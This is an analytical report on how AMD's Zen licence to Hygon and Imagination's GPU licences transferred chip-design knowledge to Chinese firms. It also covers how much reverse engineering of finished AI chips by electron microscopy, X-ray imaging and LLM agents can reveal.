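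Hygon also bought blocks that AMD did not supply, which drive signals to memory, expansion cards and USB devices, from other foreign suppliers. Those contracts had no expiry date, but each block was specific to one product, so a new generation of processor needed new blocks. By 2022 Hygon said it had replaced the foreign blocks in its next generation with ones from Chinese suppliers or its own engineers.

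The form in which Hygon received Zen is less clear. Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China* reported secondhand that AMD had not transferred the RTL, the readable code of the circuit. If so, Hygon would have had something closer to a finished block. AMD said it had put protections in place to stop anyone from reverse-engineering its technology to develop future processors.

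Some of what Hygon told the exchange is hard to reconcile with such a closed delivery. The licence lets AMD use any intellectual property that Hygon derives from AMD's technology, a clause that would have little purpose if Hygon could not change the design. Hygon's brokers reviewed the development records and concluded that, on their first chip, its engineers had gone through the whole process of designing a high-end processor and basically mastered each of the core technologies. The brokers were selling the shares, so "mastered" may be an exaggeration. But Hygon could hardly have had records of the whole process if it had only placed a finished block on a chip.

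The first chip, Dhyana, was nearly a copy of Epyc. Both had up to 32 cores, the parts of a processor that each run programs independently, and GlobalFoundries made both on a 14-nanometre process. In 2018, Hygon's programmers asked the maintainers of the Linux operating system to support Dhyana, explaining that it shared most of its architecture with AMD's chip and reused much of AMD's existing code. The hardware site AnandTech tested two of the chips in 2020 and found that their cores were almost identical to Zen, but used Chinese encryption algorithms instead of the usual ones and were slower at some kinds of arithmetic.

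Hygon also brought Dhyana to market quickly. It sent samples to a customer in August 2017, eighteen months after the agreement, and made its first sale in May 2018, less than a year after AMD launched Epyc.

### The dispute in Washington

O'Keeffe and Spegele interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former officials and chip executives. They report that Pentagon officials learned shortly before the announcement that the partners had given a presentation in China about turning the country into a leader in processors. The officials pressed AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. AMD argued that the committee had no authority over a joint venture of this kind, and the Treasury, which chairs the committee, agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department wrote to AMD that it suspected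 a breach of export controls. AMD replied that it was complying with all the rules.

AMD called the article inaccurate and incomplete. It said it had briefed the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and other agencies from 2015 onwards and had received "no objections whatsoever" to the ventures or the transfer. It also said the Commerce Department had confirmed beforehand that the technology was not restricted. Fortune (2019) noted that the Journal stood by its reporting.

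The two accounts can be reconciled on the Commerce Department, which could well have cleared the technology in 2015 and had doubts two years later, under a new administration. But AMD's claim that no agency objected doesn't fit the Journal's description of Pentagon officials looking for ways to unwind the deal, unless they stopped short of a formal objection. National-security officials also told the Journal they thought AMD had designed the two-company structure to get around regulators. AMD said the reasons were commercial and technological and that the structure complied with the regulations. Since the Intel agreement would have required something similar, the structure by itself is weak evidence of evasion.

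AMD also defended the licence by saying that the processor was slower than others already on sale in China. This is relevant to concerns about computing power, since Sugon could have bought faster chips. It does little to answer the concern about knowledge, because buying a faster chip doesn't show the buyer how to design one. The Chinese side was open about wanting that knowledge. Sun Ninghui, who headed the computing institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared the strategy to China's approach to high-speed trains, which was to import a foreign technology, absorb it and then improve on it.

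### Hygon without AMD

In June 2019 the Commerce Department put Sugon, Hygon and the joint ventures on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* reported the official reason, that Sugon was acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. AMD stopped providing technical services. But Hygon (2022) told investors in its listing announcement that nothing had so far prevented it from using the technology it had licensed, and that it had developed its later products itself.

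Samples of Hygon's second-generation chip, however, reached one customer in June 2019, the month of the listing, according to Hygon's records. The chip must have been largely finished by then, and Hygon had designed it while AMD's engineers were still available to help.

| Generation | Date | Most cores and threads | Memory | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon 1 (Dhyana) | First sale May 2018 | 32 cores, 64 threads | DDR4 | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm |
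| Hygon 2 | First sale April 2020 | 32 cores, 64 threads | DDR4 | Not disclosed |
| Hygon 3 | 2022 | 32 cores, 64 threads | DDR4 | Not disclosed |
| C86-4G | By 2025 | 64 cores, 128 threads | DDR5 | Not disclosed |
| C86-5G | June 2026 | 128 cores, 512 threads | DDR5, 16 channels | Not disclosed |

A thread is a stream of instructions, and a core that runs several at once wastes less time waiting for data. DDR5 is a newer and faster memory standard than DDR4.

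The table shows that Hygon's largest processor stayed at 32 cores from 2018 to 2022. AMD reached 64 cores in 2019, and Hygon followed roughly five years later. The gap narrowed to about three years at 128 cores, which AMD reached in 2023 and Hygon in 2026. Hygon's first chip had been less than a year behind its AMD equivalent, so losing its supplier seems to have delayed it by several years.

Some of the delay may have had more to do with factories and software than with design skill. Hygon's filings identify its suppliers only by number, probably to protect them from American pressure. Hygon warned in 2022 that it had been unable to renew contracts with some makers of design software, and that replacing them would be expensive.

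Hygon has done well commercially. Its revenue grew from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 2.3 billion in 2021, when it made its first profit, of 327 million. Hygon's *海光信息技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026) puts dividends for 2025 at 557 million yuan, or 21.88% of net profit, which implies a profit of about 2.5 billion. But these figures are a poor guide to the quality of the chips, because related companies accounted for 66% of sales in 2021 and Chinese government policy favours domestic processors.

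### How much of the later design is Hygon's own

Hygon's chips still used AMD's core up to and including the C86-4G. TweakTown's *China's new Hygon C86-7490* describes that chip's core as a customised first-generation Zen, very similar to Zen+, the minor revision that AMD released in 2018. Hygon seems to have worked mostly on the parts around the core. According to a leak that TweakTown cites, the 64-core model has four dies with 16 cores each, whereas AMD's original had eight cores per die. Hygon also had to add support for DDR5 memory, which did not exist when it signed the licence.

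This work took substantial engineering, and Hygon could not have done it with a layout alone. Either AMD gave Hygon more than a sealed design block, or Hygon's engineers reconstructed much of the design themselves.

The C86-5G could be a much larger step, but descriptions of it differ. Ubergizmo (2026) calls the microarchitecture "updated", while Wccftech, summarising a report by Hygon, calls it brand new. TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* relays a claim that Hygon has abandoned AMD's design completely. None of the three tested the chip.

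A rough calculation from Hygon's own specifications suggests that its top model's cores do more per clock cycle than original Zen cores. Ubergizmo gives the chip's speed as up to 10 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 78 billion for each of its 128 cores. An original Zen core completes at most 8 such operations per cycle, so it would have to run at 9.8 gigahertz to match that, which no server chip can do. A core that completed 32 would need only 2.4 gigahertz, an ordinary speed. A core with two full-width units for AVX-512, a set of instructions for working on 512 bits at once, would be expected to complete 32. According to heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*, the chip supports AVX-512.

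If the published speed is right, Hygon must have replaced Zen's arithmetic units. It has also gone from two threads per core to four, a change that affects most parts of a core and that no Zen processor has made. Both changes suggest that Hygon's engineers can now redesign a processor core in depth, though other parts of the core may still come from Zen.

The gain in general speed is much smaller. Hygon claims that the new core does over 15% more work per clock cycle than the last one, and Wccftech notes that Hygon had earlier claimed 17%. AMD claimed gains of 15% for Zen 2, 19% for Zen 3, 13% for Zen 4 and 16% for Zen 5, released in 2024, which compound to about 79%. If the C86-4G was roughly equal to Zen+, the C86-5G would be about level with Zen 2, a design from 2019. This comparison is approximate because manufacturers choose the programs used to measure such gains.

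Few thorough independent tests of Hygon's chips have appeared since AnandTech tested the first generation. Hygon told the exchange that its second-generation 7285, which has 32 cores, performed about as well overall as six Intel server processors from 2020. Hygon measured its own chip and took Intel's scores from a public database. None of the Intel chips had more than 28 cores, which would have helped Hygon in any comparison of whole processors. There seem to be no outside tests of the C86-5G yet.

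Hygon also remains tied to AMD through the x86 instruction set, which a new microarchitecture does not change. A chip that runs x86 software may still need licences to Intel's and AMD's patents wherever those are in force. AMD's accounts for 2021 and 2022 again included royalties from the ventures, so the two sides still treated Hygon's products as covered by the licence in those years.

The evidence therefore supports the knowledge view, but it is weaker and appears later than the Journal's investigation might suggest. For about eight years after its first sale, Hygon mostly sold AMD's core in new arrangements, so the licence mattered mainly for the chips Hygon produced. With the C86-5G, seven years after AMD's help stopped, Hygon appears to have designed substantially beyond what it received. Not all of that ability came from AMD. Three of Hygon's core technical staff had held senior research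 and development posts at Sugon before they joined, and the company has since had a decade of well-funded practice.

### The accelerators

Hygon also sells AI accelerators, which it calls DCUs. The first, Shensuan 1, went on sale in the second half of 2021. It earned a lower gross margin than the processors but helped Hygon make its first annual profit. It very probably derives from the graphics part of the licence, because Hygon sells it through the same two ventures and it runs software written for ROCm, AMD's programming system for graphics chips. Hygon announced another accelerator alongside the C86-5G in 2026.

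The accelerators may be the more important product. American officials argued about x86 and supercomputers in 2019, but from 2022 their export controls concentrated on AI chips. If the DCUs derive from AMD's graphics technology, that technology gained strategic value after its transfer. But there is less public evidence about their design than about the processors', and nothing comparable to AnandTech's test shows how much of it came from AMD.

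### Licences that led elsewhere

Chinese companies learned less from other foreign processor licences, or at least produced less with them. In January 2016, a month before AMD's deal, the American chip designer Qualcomm formed a venture with the government of Guizhou province to make server processors on Arm's architecture. Qualcomm held 45%, and the venture's chip was a version of Qualcomm's Centriq. The venture launched the chip in November 2018 and closed within months. Like Hygon, it had a modern design and a trained team, but Qualcomm had given up on server processors in 2018, and few customers had software ready for Arm servers.

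Zhaoxin has lasted longer. The Taiwanese company VIA, which has its own rights to x86, founded it with the Shanghai government in 2013. Zhaoxin began with VIA's designs, later developed its own cores and bought much of VIA's processor technology in 2020. Its engineers clearly learned to design processors, but reviewers have generally found its desktop chips years behind Intel's and AMD's. VIA's designs were already slow when Zhaoxin received them, so the difference from Hygon may be largely due to the designs each company started with.

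Wave Computing, which then owned the older American instruction set MIPS, granted CIP United of Shanghai the exclusive right to license it in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Wave went bankrupt in 2020, and its successor turned to RISC-V. Loongson, the best-known Chinese user of MIPS, had spent years designing its own cores under an architecture licence. In 2021 it introduced its own instruction set, LoongArch, and got into a legal dispute with CIP United. Loongson had received far less finished design than Hygon, so it had to do more of the work itself. It was able to give up the foreign architecture altogether, but its customers then needed new versions of their software, which Hygon's customers have never needed.

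## What Imagination's graphics licences taught Chinese chip designers

Graphics processors, or GPUs, draw images by doing many similar calculations at once, which also makes them good at running AI models. Imagination, based in Hertfordshire, is one of the few companies that can design them, and from about 2020 it licensed its technology to three Chinese companies: Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon. Most of the evidence about what Hygon learned comes from its later chips, whereas former Imagination employees have described the teaching itself. However, the contracts and course material are not public, and Imagination disputes what the employees say.

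### How a Chinese state-backed fund bought Imagination

Apple was Imagination's most important customer until 2017, when it announced that it would design its own GPUs. *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer* (Meyer, 2017) reports that the news cut Imagination's share price by 70%, and the company put itself up for sale. In September, Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm then based in California, agreed to buy it for £550 million. Datenna (2022), a company that traces Chinese ownership, puts the price at 47.4% above the market value in June.

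President Trump had just stopped Canyon Bridge from buying the American chipmaker Lattice on national-security grounds. Imagination sold its American-designed MIPS instruction set separately, to a US investor, for $65 million. That made the US government less likely to try to block Canyon Bridge's purchase of the British company too.

Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company, supplied 99% of the money in Canyon Bridge's fund. According to *How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP* (Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke, 2025), Yitai belongs to China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, whose largest shareholder is China Reform, a holding company under China's State Council.

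Ray Bingham, a Canyon Bridge partner who was then running Imagination, told British MPs that China Reform provided 99% of the fund. Imagination later corrected this to 35%. The transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), includes the correction and lists the other shareholders: an insurer, two subsidiaries of China Construction Bank and a Shenzhen investment company. Most of these are also state-owned, so the Chinese state's total share was well above 35%.

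Bingham told the MPs that China Reform was only a limited partner, with no say in running the company. But Imagination made up 95% of the value of the fund, which had only one other investment. Private equity firms normally spread both their investors and their investments, partly so that no single investor can dictate terms.

### The board dispute and the Ron Black case

Ron Black became Imagination's chief executive in early 2019 and won Apple back as a customer. In the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*, he says that at a meeting in Beijing later that year, a China Reform representative asked him to oversee the transfer of Imagination's expertise "from the heads of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers" and then lay off the British ones. He testified in the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) that they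 met in a teahouse late on a Sunday, without the Canyon Bridge partners. Black says he refused. China Reform has not commented on his allegations.

In autumn 2019 China Reform began asking for a closer role on the board, then proposed four new directors, three of them from its own group. Bingham said China Reform wanted to help Imagination sell more in China. Three senior executives, including Black, resigned in April 2020. According to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*, Steve Evans, the chief product officer, wrote that he would not work for a company "effectively controlled by the Chinese government". John Rayfield, the chief technology officer, gave MPs a commercial reason: Imagination would struggle to sell designs in the United States with such a board.

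ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported that Britain's signals intelligence and cyber-security agencies were following the dispute. China Reform dropped the nominations, which the committee chair said happened about 24 hours before the board was due to meet. Bingham cited this as proof that Canyon Bridge was in charge. It could equally show that China Reform had enough influence to bring its nominees close to appointment, and gave way only when the British government and Imagination's managers objected.

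Black withdrew his resignation, but the directors dismissed him on 10 April 2020. In December 2024 an employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair. Lennox (2024), in *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal*, reports that Black had warned of the risks of moving the headquarters to China in return for investment. According to the Employment Tribunal's *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026), which restates the main findings, the primary reason for the dismissal was Black's whistleblowing. His conduct, such as coordinating his colleagues' resignations, was a secondary reason, and the tribunal held him 20% to blame. Bingham had been willing to keep him but went along with the other directors, partly because of pressure from China Reform.

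That finding about pressure is probably the strongest public evidence that China Reform influenced how Imagination was run, but it doesn't show what Imagination's engineers taught anyone.

In January 2026 the Employment Tribunal awarded Black about $2.0 million. He had claimed losses of $257 million, but the tribunal limited his compensation because it thought he would have left within six months anyway. It also added 25% to part of the award because the company had followed no disciplinary procedure. Harold calls the outcome a settlement in *A new CEO, a cleared deck*, but the tribunal decided the main disputed sums itself.

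UK-China Transparency, a British research group that has investigated Imagination, asked the Employment Tribunal for the case documents. The tribunal refused, and in May 2026 it declined to reconsider. It said the group wanted the papers for its research on the Chinese government and had not shown that it needed them to understand the judgment.

Black can give only limited first-hand evidence about the licences. Imagination dismissed him two months before Moore Threads was founded on 11 June 2020, a date given by the company's stockbroker, CITIC Securities (2025). He told MPs in 2026 that the full transfer had since taken place, but he was relying on UK-China Transparency's reporting, so his statement doesn't independently confirm it.

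### What a graphics architecture licence includes

An architecture licence works differently for a GPU than for an ordinary processor. Arm's licensees want its instruction set because existing phone software depends on it. Games and other graphics programs usually reach the user in an intermediate form, which software called a driver translates into the GPU's own instructions, so a GPU designer can change the instruction set with each generation. The instruction set alone is worth little to a licensee, which also needs to know how to design circuits that carry out the instructions and how to write the driver.

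The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* describes the two kinds of licence. Under a standard licence, Imagination supplies a finished GPU design and helps the customer fit it into a chip. Under an architecture licence, the customer develops its own units for calculating colours and applying surface patterns, along with the caches and the connections between them, and has to balance these parts correctly.

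The trade-offs in a GPU design are difficult to learn from its files. Imagination's GPUs divide the picture into small tiles and work out which surfaces are visible in each before colouring them. This reduces memory traffic and power use, which is useful in a phone, but it affects much of the chip and the driver. An engineer could read all the code and still not know why a buffer has a certain size, or what went wrong when the designers made it smaller.

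Innosilicon has publicly acknowledged using Imagination's technology. Its first Fenghua graphics chip, from 2021, used Imagination's BXT cores, which suggests a standard licence for at least that product. Moore Threads and Biren say their architectures are their own.

### The training programmes

UK-China Transparency's account of the training comes from a former Imagination employee. As Tom's Hardware summarises it, the architecture licences had three parts:

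1. Imagination supplied the usual design files, documentation and support, which do not explain the reasons for design decisions.
2. Its senior hardware and software architects shared their own insights with the Chinese engineers. The source said Imagination had done this only once before, for Apple.
3. Its staff wrote new documents for these customers, covering internal specifications, the methods used to check the design, and the design process.

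The last two parts would be the most valuable to a company that wanted to change the design. A GPU team spends much of its time testing, and a small change to one unit can cause a rare error in another. Engineers who have the original team's testing methods can make changes with much less risk.

In 2020 Black described to MPs how a licence can turn into a transfer, although he said he was not talking about Imagination. The customer takes an ordinary licence, then pays separately for help with the source code, and later for training because its team isn't expert enough. Then some of the supplier's key employees go to work for the customer. Each step looks normal, but by the end the customer can modify and improve the design without the supplier. The former employee's account closely resembles the middle steps.

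Imagination accepts that it sold licences and trained customers. It disputes the content and purpose of the training.

| Claim | Support for it | Imagination's position |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads and Biren had licences | Former staff | Accepts this |
| The licences included training | Former staff | Accepts this and calls it normal |
| Senior architects explained their design decisions | Unnamed former staff | Denies transferring proprietary know-how |
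| Staff wrote new documents on internal methods | Unnamed former staff | Denies transferring proprietary know-how |
| The aim was to move the technology to China | Unnamed former staff, and Black on the 2019 request | Denies this |

Computing reports that two whistleblowers said the programmes were so broad that the Chinese engineers could almost certainly reproduce everything. It isn't clear whether either was UK-China Transparency's source, so there may be few separate witnesses. Imagination replied that the arrangements were "limited in scope" and that it had never considered deals "with the aim of" enabling any state to put its technology to military use. That wording leaves open what a customer might do with the technology later.

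Imagination's more general defence is that customers need training to design chips with its technology and to adapt it in the ways their licences permit. This is plausible, since nobody could use an architecture licence without some explanation of the architecture, so the dispute is mostly about how far the training went. Showing a customer how to connect a new cache is ordinary support, but explaining how Imagination decides on a cache's design comes much closer to training a competitor.

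The company also argues that it would make no strategic sense to teach customers to replace it. That would be a strong argument for a healthy licensing business, but Imagination was losing money in 2020 and, according to Bingham, was spending more than 80% of its revenue on research. A large payment from a new customer could have been attractive even if it meant losing later sales. AMD made a similar choice when it licensed Zen. If Black's account of the Beijing meeting is right, Imagination's largest backer also had its own reasons to want the transfer.

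Later events provide some support for Imagination. UK-China Transparency's source expected the company to close once the Chinese firms had its know-how, but it is still in business under Canyon Bridge. Its workforce fell from 1,100 in 2016 to 520 in 2023, but it was already down to 804 by mid-2017, before the takeover.

### Signs of Imagination's work in later chips

Moore Threads released its first GPU in 2021, according to Chen and Li (2025), analysts at the Chinese broker Huaan Securities. That was less than nineteen months after the company's founding. Hygon took eighteen months to get from its agreement with AMD to its first samples, even though it started with a finished core. A new company could hardly have designed a complete GPU from scratch in that time, so the first Moore Threads chip very probably contained licensed designs.

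threedots.ovh's *A look at modern PowerVR (MTT) drivers* (2022) identifies Moore Threads' cards as based on PowerVR, Imagination's graphics brand. It reports that the early Windows driver lacked several standard programming interfaces, and it advises against buying the card for Windows. Other reviewers found in 2023 that the company's S80 card was far slower in games than Nvidia cards with similar theoretical arithmetic speed. If Imagination's architects did explain everything they knew, Moore Threads had not yet turned that knowledge into a well-balanced product. But Imagination's customers mostly made phones and similar devices, so it may have had little recent experience of Windows games to pass on.

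Moore Threads' prospectus of November 2025 instead describes its GPUs as self-developed since 2020. A company seeking a Shanghai listing has good reason to stress this, and the description could also be accurate for a GPU designed under an architecture licence. Moore Threads could also have drawn on expertise from outside Imagination. Several of its executives came from Nvidia and AMD, according to Huajin Securities' *摩尔线程（688795.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), and its founder, Zhang Jianzhong, had spent 15 years at Nvidia. The company also spent 3.8 billion yuan on research and development from 2022 to 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast-Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025).

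Some of Moore Threads' later work goes beyond phone graphics. The company introduced a new architecture every year from 2021 to 2024 and now offers systems that link ten thousand of its processors for AI. Imagination has never sold anything like them, so Moore Threads is unlikely to have learned how to build them from Imagination's licences. In December 2025 Moore Threads announced a fifth architecture, Huagang, with what it described as a new instruction set.

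The other two licensees are harder to judge. Biren's BR100, from 2022, is an AI processor with no graphics hardware, so Imagination's method of drawing in tiles would have been useless in it. Anything Biren learned from Imagination would be less visible, such as testing methods or the design of the arithmetic units. Innosilicon presented its third Fenghua chip in 2025 and said it used the open RISC-V instruction set, which suggests the company was moving away from Imagination's cores.

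An analyst could test more directly whether a Chinese company's chip contains Imagination's design. Imagination Technologies' *Open Source GPU Driver* provides driver code for its Rogue family of GPUs and describes their registers, the storage locations through which a driver controls the chip. The analyst could compare these with the Chinese company's driver. If the registers had the same layout and the chip needed the same workarounds for obscure faults, it would almost certainly contain Imagination's design. This would not prove illegal copying, because the licence may allow it, or show that the Chinese engineers understood the design.

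A team that had learned from Imagination would be able to change the parts of the GPU that are hardest to change, fix the resulting errors and do it again in the next generation without help. Its instruction set and registers might then look nothing like Imagination's, even though the engineers were applying what Imagination's architects had taught them. An investigator would need training documents, the licensees' development records or engineers willing to speak under their own names to trace this learning. Nobody seems to have published such evidence or a thorough driver comparison.

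### After the US listing

In October 2023 the United States put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware says Innosilicon was also listed, but Computing names only the other two. Tom's Hardware concludes that Imagination can no longer supply the listed companies, which will have to develop new generations themselves. How far American rules bind a British supplier depends partly on how much American technology its product contains, though few suppliers would want to risk breaking them.

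Moore Threads kept growing after the listing. Its revenue rose from 124 million yuan in 2023 to 438 million in 2024, according to Huajin Securities, and the company forecast that revenue would roughly triple in 2025. Its fourth architecture came out in 2024, but its engineers must have done much of the work before the listing, as Hygon's engineers had with their second chip. That makes Huagang a better test of what Moore Threads' engineers can do without Imagination.

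Imagination can still teach other Chinese companies. Harold reports that, as of 2026, it was selling GPU designs in China for electric vehicles and desktop computers. Engineers who learn from those licences can later move to other companies, including ones on the Entity List.

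## What can be learned from a finished chip

A company that buys a finished chip gets none of the documents or explanations that Imagination's licensees received, but it gets the complete circuit in silicon and metal and can take the chip apart. If a buyer can learn much that way, selling older AI chips to China transfers technical knowledge as well as computing power.

Reverse engineering has worked on small chips. In the 1970s three engineers photographed Intel's 8080 processor, drew its circuit from the pictures and took the result to AMD, which sold a copy before it had a licence from Intel. The 8080 had a few thousand transistors, while a current AI chip has tens of billions, most too small to see with an optical microscope.

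### From the package to the circuit

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) surveys 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Analysts begin by dissolving a plastic package with acid or milling off a metal lid. They often sacrifice one chip by cutting through it to reveal the thickness and material of every layer. They may be able to identify the manufacturing process by comparing this cross-section with a database of known processes, according to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of reverse-engineering attacks.

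They then strip a second chip layer by layer, using chemicals, polishing or ion beams, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because going too far destroys part of the next layer.

Each photograph covers only a tiny part of the chip, so software joins overlapping photographs into a mosaic. It also has to line up the mosaics of different layers so that each vertical connection meets the right wire above and below.

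Next, software labels the wires, vertical connections and transistors. Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small patterns that the designer reuses, such as an AND gate. A program can compare each part of the image with a library of these patterns. Machine-learning models can also do the labelling, but a model trained on one chip often does badly on another. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will still have to correct the results by hand. Once the labels are right, a program traces the wires from cell to cell and produces a netlist.

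The netlist shows how the gates connect but not what they are for. Analysts look for groups of gates that belong together. For example, the bits of one number usually go through the same operation and are controlled by the same signals, so the gates that handle each bit look alike. Analysts can match such groups against known adders or counters, and then work out the sequence of steps that the control circuits follow. Most research covers these early stages, and experts still work out the purpose of the whole design by hand.

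### The size of the task

Nvidia's H100 has an area of about 800 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, one millimetre is 200,000 pixels long, so each layer of the chip needs

800 × 200,000² = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels.

*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) says that a modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring. Images of 15 wiring layers and one transistor layer would total about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ pixels, or about 510 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

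An electron microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would take 37 days to image each layer and nearly 20 months to image all 16. Specialised microscopes with dozens of beams can exceed a billion pixels a second, which would cut the total to six days. These times don't include stripping the layers, refocusing or repeating bad images.

An analyst could also skip most of the chip. The upper layers of wiring are coarse enough to photograph with larger pixels, and the full H100 design contains 144 nearly identical processing units. If one unit took up 3 square millimetres, the slower microscope could photograph all 16 of its layers in a little over two days. So a well-funded laboratory could probably image the parts that matter, and imaging time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

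Errors are a bigger problem. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* gives the density of advanced chips as more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, an 800-square-millimetre chip could hold 80 billion transistors, or up to 20 billion simple gates with four transistors each. If the software misread one gate in a million, the netlist would contain 20,000 mistakes. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and leftover metal can seem to join two wires. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all published methods of analysing netlists assume there are no errors.

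Published research is also far behind the newest chips. Of the 40 papers in the survey that disclosed the manufacturing process studied, most covered processes between 180 and 28 nanometres. Four covered 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, which entered production around 2022.

Governments and commercial laboratories may be well ahead of the published research. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and its practical uses are mostly in national security and supply-chain checks, where few people publish. TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells analyses of commercial chips, identified SMIC's 7-nanometre process from a finished chip in 2022.

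### X-ray images of commercial chips

X-rays pass through a chip, so analysts can image it without stripping its layers. No existing lens can focus X-rays finely enough to show a modern circuit directly. Researchers instead use ptychography, in which they shine a narrow beam on many overlapping spots and record the interference pattern from each. A computer then works out which structure would have produced all the patterns. To get a three-dimensional image, researchers rotate the sample and repeat the scan at different angles.

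Levi and Aeppli's team bought an Intel Pentium processor in a shop for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide, thin enough for an X-ray beam to pass through. In 2017 the team published three-dimensional images of its copper wiring. In a second method, the researchers tilted the chip so that they could scan it without cutting out a sample. To test this on a 16-nanometre chip, they put a small flaw into their copy of its design file. The mismatch between the file and the X-ray image was obvious.

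The sharpest images so far date from 2024 and have a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chip as an AMD Ryzen processor made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. To correct for a slight wobble in their beam, the researchers took many very short exposures, worked out where the beam had been in each, and added up those that matched. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

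| Chip | Area imaged | Resolution | Time | Time for 800 mm² at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium G3260, 22 nm | Cylinder 10 µm wide | 15 nm | Not given | – |
| 16 nm chip, overview | 0.3 mm square | 500 nm | 30 hours | 30 years |
| 16 nm chip, detail | 40 µm wide | 19 nm | 60 hours | 3,400 years |
| AMD Ryzen, 7 nm | Less than 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours | 190,000 years |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the 40-micrometre area as a square and the Ryzen sample as a circle 5 micrometres across. These methods are still far from imaging a complete AI chip. After an upgrade to the Swiss X-ray source, the 40 hours could in theory fall to one, but an 800-square-millimetre chip would still take more than 4,000 years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better sources and optics would deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scanning speed rose in proportion, the 19-nanometre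 scan would take about four months, though at that resolution it would miss much of the detail in the transistors.

Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, several of whom helped produce the 2024 images, accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose saving time by using the regular structure that manufacturing gives chips.

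Other groups are trying to make imaging faster and more convenient. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) estimates that rotating the sample continuously, rather than in steps, could shorten a full scan with a related method from about four hours to 30 minutes. *BeST* (2026) tested a new image-reconstruction method on part of a 40-nanometre STMicroelectronics microcontroller.

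The best results all need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. China has its own, including one in Shanghai and a newer one near Beijing. Laboratory machines are much less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports using a laboratory machine to image chip features 160 nanometres wide, while commercial tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. For now, X-rays are most useful for examining a small area an analyst has already chosen.

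### Using AI to recover readable code

Nobody can recover a chip's original RTL, its readable code, from the silicon. But two papers from November 2026 show that AI can write new RTL that does the same thing as the original, at least for small circuits.

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, gave language models netlists without meaningful names. Their program first divides the netlist into pieces. Each piece contains all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related registers (the small memories that hold numbers inside a circuit). A separate AI agent rewrites each piece as short RTL. A checking program then either proves that the code matches the gates or finds an input for which it doesn't, in which case the agent can try again. Other agents combine the pieces, with a proof at every step.

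A gate-by-gate copy would also pass such a proof, so the researchers counted a result as a success only if it removed more than 60% of the basic logic operators. Their method succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 when a model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the median cost was under a dollar. The largest circuit was a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates, on which an earlier version of the method succeeded in one of two runs. It failed in all three runs on an encryption circuit with only 3,375 gates, so size isn't the only difficulty.

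*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. These circuits had no memory, so their outputs depended only on the current inputs, which makes them easier to analyse. In one case the model couldn't explain why its code gave wrong answers, so it asked for tests around the largest values. The circuit treated a sum of 511 as 511 but a sum of 512 as −512, which showed that it stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number. The model then corrected its code.

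An AI chip could have about a million times as many gates as the simplified 80386, although many are in repeated units. Both teams also started with perfect netlists, which nobody gets from photographs of a real chip. Even so, a step that used to take an expert a lot of time now costs a few dollars for a small circuit. If this progress continues, the main obstacle will be the physical work of stripping and imaging a chip without errors.

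### What a rival gains

| Information | Can an analyst recover it? | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and materials | Yes | Moderate for a foundry |
| Floor plan | Yes, fairly cheaply | Moderate for a designer |
| Circuit of a small block | Yes, with effort | High if the block is hard to design |
| Circuit of a whole AI chip | In principle | Uncertain, and lower as the chip ages |
| Readable code | Not the original, but equivalent code for small circuits | High |
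| Tests and design reasons | No | High |
| Process settings | No | High |
| Drivers and programming tools | No, they are mostly separate from the chip | High |

A foundry can learn from a competitor's dimensions and materials which choices worked, and so avoid some dead ends. Levi and Aeppli found that the details in their images were like fingerprints and revealed much about how each company made its chips. Levi told Tom's Hardware that one could see good engineering in one chip and "the slipshod in another". But a foundry that knows the shape of a competitor's transistor still has to work out for itself how to make billions of them.

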